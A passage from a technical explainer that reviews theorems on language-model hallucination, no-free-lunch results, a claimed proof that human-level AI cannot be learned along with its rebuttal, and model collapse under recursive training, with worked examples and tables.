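- The training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true.

Kalai and Vempala call the last of these *regularity*, and also prove weaker bounds for cases where it holds only roughly. Regularity fails for people with predictable habits. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and make correct statements about days it has never read about.

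The paper claims less than its title suggests. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The result gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, since most real references appear many times in the training data. Models have been notorious for inventing references, so there must be other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one.

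They also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum rate. A simple program can repeat facts from its training data most of the time and, with probability M, pick an unseen statement at random. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most a share M of its statements are false.

### From recognizing errors to making them

The formula above works poorly for birthdays, the usual illustration of this theory. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so R is 1/364 and 300R is about 0.82. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the right-hand side is negative, and the bound guarantees nothing at 99% confidence.

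Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, avoid this problem by comparing generation with a simpler task. Someone mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones, and a classifier has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The bound is then

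generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and their real probability.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, which adds to the model's errors. If it rejects true statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, so their total is at most V/E. A calibrated model gives rejected statements as a group the same probability they have in reality, so any of that probability that doesn't go to true statements must go to false ones.

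If a model recognizes 80% of true birthday statements, weighted by how often they occur, and rejects the other 20% along with every false one, its classification error is 10%, because true statements are half the test. The generation error is then at least 20% − 1/364 − δ, or about 19.7% when δ is zero. This is consistent with the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

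The paper extends this analysis to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". It also describes two models that never make errors if the training data contain none. One always says "I don't know", and the other only recites training text. Both are useless for predicting text, which is the aim of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The theorem therefore covers models that predict text well, so it matters what happens to them after pretraining.

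### Calibration after post-training

After pretraining, companies give a model further training, called *post-training*, to make it follow instructions and avoid bad answers. Kalai and Vempala reprint two graphs from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. The two matched closely before post-training and clearly less well afterwards, while OpenAI reported fewer hallucinations after post-training. This fits the theory, in which a model can reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration.

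GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence about current products, however. The model is more than three years old, and Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem uses a different property, which concerns the probability of each fact added up over all the ways of wording it. They concede that computing this may be intractable for many models. A company could therefore publish excellent calibration curves for exams without checking whether its model meets the theorem's premise.

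Losing calibration may not reduce hallucination much. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the premises about sparse facts and unrecognizable truths but replace calibration with a property they call *innovation*, meaning that the model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with this property hallucinates with high probability. Suppose a model makes unseen statements 5% of the time, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. On average, all but a millionth of those statements will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

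Training on more data does not remove this limit as long as the model keeps innovating. But Das and Srivastava keep the premise that the training data do not indicate which new statements are true. In their framework, a fact is a statement that can occur in the source of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct sum that nobody has written down would count as a hallucination, which is far from the everyday meaning of the word.

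### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but cannot lower it.

Two hypothetical models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 4 right.

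| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

The usual score puts B ahead, even though B made 36 false statements. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring in roughly this way. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would be enough while all the prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

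The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that scoring rules cause hallucination in products. Whether they do depends on how strongly companies train and select models for high scores on these tests. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know this, but they also had a reason to blame public benchmarks for a fault in their employer's products.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports trials in which models answered short factual questions wrongly. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for coauthor Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout were asked for the title of his dissertation, with no web search, and none gave the right title or year. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3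 always answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. The rarity of a fact can't explain this last error, since anyone can count the letters.

A few hand-picked questions cannot show how often a model hallucinates, and companies have since released newer models. Measuring the rate requires a fixed set of questions and separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers, as in the table above. The rate also depends on whether the system can search the web, so a rate measured for a model alone may not apply to a product built on it.

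### Systems that look things up or decline to answer

All of these results are compatible with systems that do not hallucinate. The simplest is a program that answers from a database of checked facts and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no false statements as long as the database is correct. It may decline to answer most questions, but its existence means that no theorem can prove every question-answering system must sometimes invent facts.

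Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to models that consult outside knowledge. The diagonal argument fixes the model's answers and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. If the system looks up the truth before answering, its answers change when the truth does, and the construction fails. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They say that a model that answers a question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", but that world need not be the real one.

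Kalai and Vempala likewise recommend consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training data. But Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models that search and retrieve. Their inequality holds for such models, but it may imply very little about them. A model that can look up a birthday will classify birthday statements accurately, so the term on the right-hand side that forces errors is small.

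In practice, a real search is less reliable than a perfect database. It may miss the right document, as the embedding models did on LIMIT. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which models summarizing or translating a document added facts that were not in it, despite instructions to use nothing else. They see no statistical reason why this must happen, since a system can compare its output with the document and discard mistakes. They also cite several studies in which researchers could detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity or by asking it further questions. This suggests that models could decline to answer more often than they do.

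The table applies the premises to a pretrained model, a chatbot without search, and the database program.

| Premise | Kind | Pretrained model | Chatbot without search | Database program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is computable (Xu and colleagues) | Design | Met | Met | Met |
| It learns about the truth only from training examples (Xu and colleagues) | Training data | Met | Met | Not met |
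| Inputs can be of any length (Xu and colleagues) | Task | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| It is calibrated at the level of facts (Kalai and Vempala) | Design | Not a matter documents can settle | Not a matter documents can settle | Does not arise |
| It makes statements outside its training data (Das and Srivastava) | Design | Met | Met | Not met |
| Nothing reveals which unseen statements are true (both statistical papers) | Training data and task | Depends on the kind of fact | Depends on the kind of fact | Does not arise |

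The statistical results give good reason to expect that a chatbot will invent birthdays if it cannot search and rarely declines to answer. They apply much less to a chatbot's arithmetic, or to a product that checks a reliable source before it answers.

### Errors and variety

Another group of theorems is about how much variety a model must give up to avoid errors. The setting comes from Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2024 work on *language generation in the limit*. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals the strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language.

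Suppose each language consists of the multiples of a secret number, and the first examples are 12 and 20. The number must divide both, so it is 1, 2 or 4. The algorithm can produce multiples of 4, which are correct in all three cases. But if the number is 2, the algorithm leaves out half the language until an example such as 6 appears. If it produced all even numbers straight away, it would make errors whenever the number was 4.

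Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm eventually stops making errors, but its output may cover a vanishingly small part of the language. Kalai and colleagues summarize later work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result makes errors unavoidable only if the model must produce that full range. A product that answers factual questions doesn't have to, since its users want one correct answer.

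In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm make errors forever and limit only how often they occur. They prove that some collections are impossible to generate with finitely many errors but possible with infinitely many, even if the share of errors falls to zero. For every rate above zero, they also construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with errors at that rate but no lower. In the worst collection, an opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

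These new limits arise only for uncountable collections of languages. There are only countably many computer programs, so programs can define only countably many languages, and any uncountable collection must include languages that no program can define. The rates are also asymptotic and describe an endless sequence of examples in the worst possible order, so they cannot be compared with the percentage of wrong answers on a test.

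### Language models as formal systems

Buono (2026) tries to apply a theorem of logic to language models in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a September 2026 draft. Buono defines a "finite syntactic system" as one that consists of finitely many variables, function symbols, starting expressions and rewriting rules. A rewriting rule replaces one pattern of symbols with another, such as 0 + x with x. Buono claims that every such system, if it is coherent and expressive enough, has at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce by itself. Buono means the claim to cover neural networks, legal systems and economic models, and describes language models as systems of this kind in an appendix.

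Finiteness is easy to establish, because a model has finitely many weights and rewriting rules can simulate any program. But such rules derive the successive states of a computation, so to apply the theorem, one has to specify which states count as statements the model asserts and what counts as the negation of a statement.

Coherence means that the system never derives both a statement and its negation. If a model's answers count as derivations, DeepSeek-V3 failed this condition when it gave three birthdays for one person. Expressiveness means that the system contains enough arithmetic to encode statements about its own derivations. A model can write fluently about arithmetic without its outputs forming such a system. Buono's appendix addresses the objection that language models may not be expressive enough, but the general theorem assumes expressiveness rather than proving it. Applying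 the theorem to a particular model would require evidence that the model meets both conditions.

The theorem's setup also needs correction. Buono says that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable because it can list all derivations. The program will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. Alonzo Church's 1936 work implies that no program can decide derivability for coherent systems with enough arithmetic. The argument also relies on the existence of "frozen" expressions, which match no rule. But every expression matches the rule that replaces x with x, so adding that rule leaves no frozen expressions, even though it doesn't change what the system can derive. Finally, Buono's worked example has infinitely many starting expressions, although the definition allows only finitely many.

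Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem does not depend on any of these steps, and Buono mentions the standard Gödelian proof as an alternative. But that proof would not make hallucination inevitable either. Incompleteness means that a system cannot prove some true statements, and it can leave them unproved without asserting anything false.

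## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned

The statistical bounds on hallucination assume that the training data contain no information about which unseen statements are true. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, in which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average, make a similar assumption about everything a learner has not seen. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists made a more specific claim, that they had proved no feasible method can learn human-level intelligence from data. Applying Wolpert's theorems or the 2024 result to a real system requires knowing the range of problems the system must handle.

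### Predicting the fourth value

Suppose a learner has to work out a rule that turns two bits into one. The rule can give 0 or 1 for each of the four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The learner sees the rule's output for three inputs and has to predict its output for the fourth.

| Input | Value seen | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
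| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | ? | 1 | 0 |

Only OR and exclusive-or fit the three visible values. The fourth value is 1 under OR and 0 under exclusive-or. If both rules count equally, a learner that predicts either value is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. This holds for all eight ways the three visible values could have come out, because each leaves exactly two rules, which disagree about the fourth value.

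In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example in which someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds both for an algorithm that predicts the past will repeat itself and for one that predicts the opposite.

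The theorems seem to undermine standard practice. In cross-validation, a developer tests several candidate methods on data held back from training and keeps the most accurate one. Anti-cross-validation, which would keep the least accurate one, does equally well on new cases when results are averaged over all possible problems.

This result depends on giving every possible rule equal weight, which is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each value in the table. The first three tosses then carry no information about the fourth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this an "explicit assumption that learning is impossible", and they see no good reason to make it. If OR were three times as likely as exclusive-or, the learner that predicts 1 would be right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the learner that predicts 0.

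### Justifying a learning algorithm

A weaker version of the theorem needs no averaging. For every learning algorithm, there is some problem on which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, concludes that every learning algorithm must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

This version also depends on the task. Sterkenburg gives the example of estimating the long-run share of breakfasts that are tasty. Always answering with the share so far works whenever a long-run share exists. If breakfasts are tasty only at weekends, for instance, the answers approach 2/7. Predicting whether each breakfast will be tasty is harder, and a diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method can learn to do it for every computable pattern.

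Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms can still be justified, because they take as input both the data and a set of candidate rules. (Statisticians call this set a model, which here does not mean a trained network.) The developer chooses the set, and it contains the bias, so one can ask whether the algorithm uses the candidates well.

Suppose the candidates are all the rules except exclusive-or and its opposite, which leaves the 14 that a single threshold unit can compute. One algorithm picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the three visible values and tosses a coin if two candidates tie. On the data in the table, it picks OR, since exclusive-or is not a candidate. A second algorithm picks the candidate with the most mistakes.

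| Rules that could be true | First algorithm right about the fourth value | Second algorithm right about the fourth value |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, equally likely | 8 in 16 | 8 in 16 |
| The 14 candidates, equally likely | 8 in 14 | 6 in 14 |

The first algorithm is better if the true rule is among the candidates, but mathematics cannot establish that it is. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no purely logical argument can show that the future will resemble the past, and that an argument from past experience would be circular. A developer who chooses a set of candidates is making a judgment about the world that may be wrong.

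### The learning problem of Dr Ingenia

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their claim does not give all problems equal weight. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the input, and *intractable* if no method does. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

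They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. A situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

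Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might display eight of them, chance is about 0.8%, so a program that was right 1% of the time would beat it by 0.2 percentage points. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia's method needs only some probability of success, δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

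Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program that meets the standard exists. They argue that because real engineers have noisier data and higher standards, a proof of intractability under these easier conditions must also hold in practice.

### The reduction

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and not specially connected with human cognition. It provides a source of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a limit k on program length. It also comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

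1. Some efficient program no longer than k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program that short does better than chance, except by an amount that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows.

The task is to determine which case holds. This can be hard even though the cases are far apart. Suppose a cipher with a secret key computes y from x. A short program that contains the key predicts every y, but the values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

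Van Rooij and colleagues take the NP-hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work. This means an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is therefore conditional, like the limit on transformers.

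The argument then runs as follows. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient method M.

1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, so there are two possible behaviours and chance is one half. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times on examples from this source, and keep every program it produces.
3. Test each program on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

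In case 2, no program that M is allowed to produce can clearly beat chance, so the answer is right. In case 1, a good program exists and each run of M has some probability of finding one. If that probability is 1%, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Testing a program on a million fresh examples measures its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to detect a margin of 1%. These steps are all efficient if M is, so M would give an efficient method for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M does not exist, and call this the Ingenia Theorem.

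### The conclusions they draw

They infer from the theorem that any AI system produced in the near future is at best a "decoy", which may impress people but does not approximate human behaviour. They say such systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations and cannot meet even the theorem's low standard. They extend this to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they consider open-ended enough to raise the same difficulty. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece cannot help, because if engineers could efficiently model the pieces and put them together, they would have an efficient way to model the whole.

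They mainly target the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim must have an efficient procedure that provably finds such a system, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure. That requirement is too strict, since engineers often succeed with methods that nobody has proved will work. But it is fair to ask people who call something inevitable for evidence, and doing so doesn't require the theorem.

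The Dutch-language trade publication Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to create human-level intelligence with machine learning, and quoted van Rooij as calling it "onmogelijk" (impossible). After an earlier talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024) had described the result more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Those assumptions would be an inductive bias. The published proof has a more serious gap concerning the data.

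### One letter for two distributions

The reduction runs M on examples from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, and nothing guarantees that it would work on the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to an inconsistent use of D. The informal argument uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently, and the appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

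If D is human behaviour, M can exist without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. If D is arbitrary, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything that an efficient program can compute. Guerzhoy notes that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. Valiant's theory of learning is similarly demanding. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a learner in this theory must learn every function in a class on every distribution of examples.

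Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so one can replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Guerzhoy's second example is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy for images of any size. This example avoids the objection that ImageNet is a single finite collection, while the theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow.

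The proof ignores structure such as the rules of chess. Any distribution of human chess moves has to reflect those rules, which excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem is hard, without examining that puzzle. A SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "a or not b or c", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every condition is true. No known method solves all such puzzles efficiently. But if every condition has at most two letters, an efficient method exists, because each choice forces others and contradictions soon appear.

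This also undermines the claim that real engineering must be harder than Dr Ingenia's task. Her cleaner data and lower standard make her task easier, but her method must handle every efficiently sampleable distribution, a requirement no real engineer faces.

### Attempts to repair the proof

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which Guerzhoy considers the first barrier. The paper doesn't prove that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary, which is one possible reply. Guerzhoy says such a proof would be very interesting.

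Even with a definition, an impossibility theorem about actual human behaviour alone would be false if an efficient program no longer than K produces that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces it. If that program is efficient and short enough, a learning method that ignores its data and always outputs the program would solve Dr Ingenia's problem. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it would exist, so no theorem could rule out every method for that one distribution. Guerzhoy makes the underlying point that a good model exists for any particular computable function. A repaired theorem would have to cover a family of distributions, perhaps the behaviour of every possible human population, and its proof would have to establish that the family is varied enough to contain a hard problem.

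Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. If people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input beyond recovery, then some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since working memory is limited. With pen and paper, they write down intermediate steps, and the problem may be easier to learn from data that include those steps. If the data omit them, the problem may become unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building a human-like system, because other people can't predict those messages either. The algorithms people follow may also be close to existing computer code, which could be in the learner's training data.

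The last barrier is inductive bias. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, combine neighbouring pixels first, which suits photographs because nearby pixels usually belong to the same object. A learner with the right bias could succeed even if a search without one is hopeless. Guerzhoy accepts that good biases for learning human-level intelligence may never be found, but he knows of no proof that they cannot be.

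Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a repaired proof. The closest thing to a defence is their earlier point that the proof considers only distributions a program can sample efficiently. Human behaviour plausibly meets this condition, but so does the output of many ciphers, so the condition does not restrict the proof to human behaviour.

Guerzhoy has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and says so. But van Rooij and colleagues claimed a theorem about human behaviour, so they need to show that human behaviour belongs to the hard kind. They haven't done this, so their theorem leaves open whether human behaviour can be learned. A company that says its methods are certain to reach human-level intelligence needs to show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy's objections don't show that.

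### Evidence about human behaviour

The table applies the theorem to a language model that a company trains on human text.

| Premise | Kind | What is known | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program has a maximum length | Resources | The weights and code take up a finite amount of storage | Met |
| Situations can be of any length | Task | The context window is finite | Not met |
| The method must learn from any efficiently sampleable distribution | Training data and task | The company needs it to learn only from human data | Not met |
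| For a repaired theorem: human behaviour belongs to a family that is hard to learn | Training data and task | Nobody has proved or disproved this | Not a matter documents can settle |

Architecture documents can give the number of layers and weights, and sometimes list the training data. They cannot show whether the last premise is true, because it is about how people behave. Two companies could publish identical designs, but one could train its model on chess games and the other on the output of a cipher. The first model might learn well and the second not at all.

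Experiments can provide some evidence. The theorem's standard for success is so low that a modest result would meet it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens. Even if a person might give 10²⁴ of them, a random reply would be human-like with a probability of only 10⁻⁷⁶. A chatbot that gave a human-like reply just once in a hundred attempts would beat chance by almost one percentage point. It is therefore hard to accept van Rooij and colleagues' inference that current chatbots fall below this standard in ordinary conversation. They allow that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations, so the harder question is how chatbots perform as situations become more complex.

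One could study this by training a series of systems on longer and longer situations and measuring how many examples and how much computation each needs to reach the same accuracy. If the requirements grew slowly, human behaviour would seem to have structure the learner can use. If they rose steeply, the behaviour might be of the hard kind, or the learner might have the wrong inductive bias. Comparing several designs would help separate these explanations. One could also rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way, which keeps all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. If a convolutional network then learned much less well, its earlier success must have depended on a match between its bias and the structure of photographs. All such experiments cover a limited range of lengths, so they cannot confirm or refute an asymptotic claim.

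Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which careful tests of speech recognition, vision and language found differences between AI systems and people. These studies are good evidence that the tested systems were not human-like, but poor evidence that learning human-like AI is intractable, since a system can also differ from people because of its training data or design. The researchers also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If every success is blamed on a weak test, no experiment could count against their conclusion.

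Children are also evidence that human behaviour can be learned with a suitable inductive bias, because they come to behave like the people around them after a limited number of examples. But they start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and they learn by acting in the world as well as by observing it, so their success does not show that engineers can find such a bias.

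## Model collapse and what happens to the old training data

Dr Ingenia's examples came directly from people, but a language model that learns from recent web pages also learns from text that earlier models wrote. If each model learns mainly from its predecessor's output, rare words and facts disappear first, and later the output as a whole can degrade, which researchers call *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) that collapse is inevitable in simple settings where each model learns only from the one before. Whether those proofs apply to a product depends largely on what its developer does with the old training data.

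### Refitting a normal distribution

In the simplest case, each "model" is a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has a mean μ and a variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n numbers from it, compute their mean and variance, and use these as the next model. Write x̄ for the mean of the sample. Then

(1/n)Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The left-hand side is the new variance. On the right, the first term has an expected value of σ² and the second σ²/n, so the expected new variance is (1 − 1/n)σ². With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 1,000 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of the original, or about 0.004%.

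Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and Shumailov's theorem assumes this correction. The expected variance then stays at σ² forever, but by the theorem the variance itself still tends to zero with probability 1. This is possible because the errors multiply. Suppose the variance rises or falls by half with equal probability in each generation. Its average does not change, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. The variance shrinks in most sequences, while in a few it grows enough to keep the average up. With n = 100, a typical sequence again has about 0.004% of its variance left after 1,000 generations.

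In the theorem, the expected squared distance between the original distribution and its successors also grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this growth to the mean, not to the loss of variance. Each refit moves the mean by a random amount whose expected square is σ²/n, and over t generations these add up to tσ²/n. If the variance estimate divides by n instead of n − 1, the expected variance shrinks with each generation, and so do the expected squares of the moves, whose sum never exceeds σ². The variance vanishes in both versions, but the expected squared distance grows without limit only in the n − 1 version.

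Word frequencies behave similarly. Suppose each new corpus is made by drawing M words at random, with replacement, from the previous corpus of M words. A word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus, and then it can never return. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a 2024 analysis, finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus.

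Schaeffer and colleagues argue from a similar calculation that, with a dataset the size of the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, in which only one outcome is left. This does not mean rare material is safe, since a fact that appears once can vanish in a single step. They agree that the loss of rare data is a real problem.

The result also assumes a fixed sample size. If generation t draws 100t² numbers (100, then 400, then 900), about 98.4% of the expected variance remains however long the process runs, even though every generation discards the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how fast the training set has to grow to prevent collapse.

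### Nine generations of OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in blocks of 64 tokens. For every block, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

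The experiment measured *perplexity* on real test text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations were trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Performance degraded only slightly in a variant that added a random 10% of the original data at each generation. That variant also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the 10%.

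Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model assigned very high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To rule out repeated phrases as the cause of the collapse, the researchers also ran a version that penalized repetition, and the perplexity doubled.

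The experiment differs from the theory in two ways. The theory assumes random samples, while the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out rare ones from the start. They also started each generation of training from a model already trained on real text, which probably slowed the damage.

### Adding to the old data

Most early experiments replaced the training data at each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when data accumulate, so that each model trains on the original data and everything earlier models generated.

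Their theorem is about linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns its weights from T real examples. Each model then produces T new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh noise, as training data for its successors. The expected error of model n, not counting the noise itself, is

- with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,
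- with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The first formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The sum in the second formula is at most π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of generations.

To see why, suppose each model is a single number, the average of its training data, and the true value is w. The noise in the first batch shifts the average by e₁, so the first model is w + e₁. It generates a second batch, whose average is w + e₁ + e₂. If this batch replaces the first, the second model is also w + e₁ + e₂, and the errors keep adding up. If the data accumulates, the second model averages both batches and is w + e₁ + e₂/2. In generation i, the new batch is only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes eᵢ/i instead of eᵢ, and the expected square of that contribution is smaller by a factor of i².

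The table gives the expected error of the hundredth model for σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. The first model's error is 0.1.

| Training data for the hundredth model | Expected error |
|---|---|
| One batch from the latest model | 10 |
| 100 batches' worth of examples from the latest model | 0.52 |
| The real batch and 99 synthetic ones | 0.16 |
| 100 real batches | 0.0009 |

The second row assumes that every earlier model also got a correspondingly larger dataset from its predecessor. The error in that row grows with the logarithm of n, so larger synthetic datasets are no substitute for the old data. The last row shows that a bounded error can still be large, because the same amount of real data would make the error about 180 times smaller than accumulation does.

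The proof requires independent, normally distributed inputs, at least d + 2 examples and batches of equal size. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the result beyond this kind of regression. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

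### Language models trained on TinyStories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset of the same size. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. *Temperature* controls how varied the generated text is, and a low setting favours the most likely tokens.

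| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Tenth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

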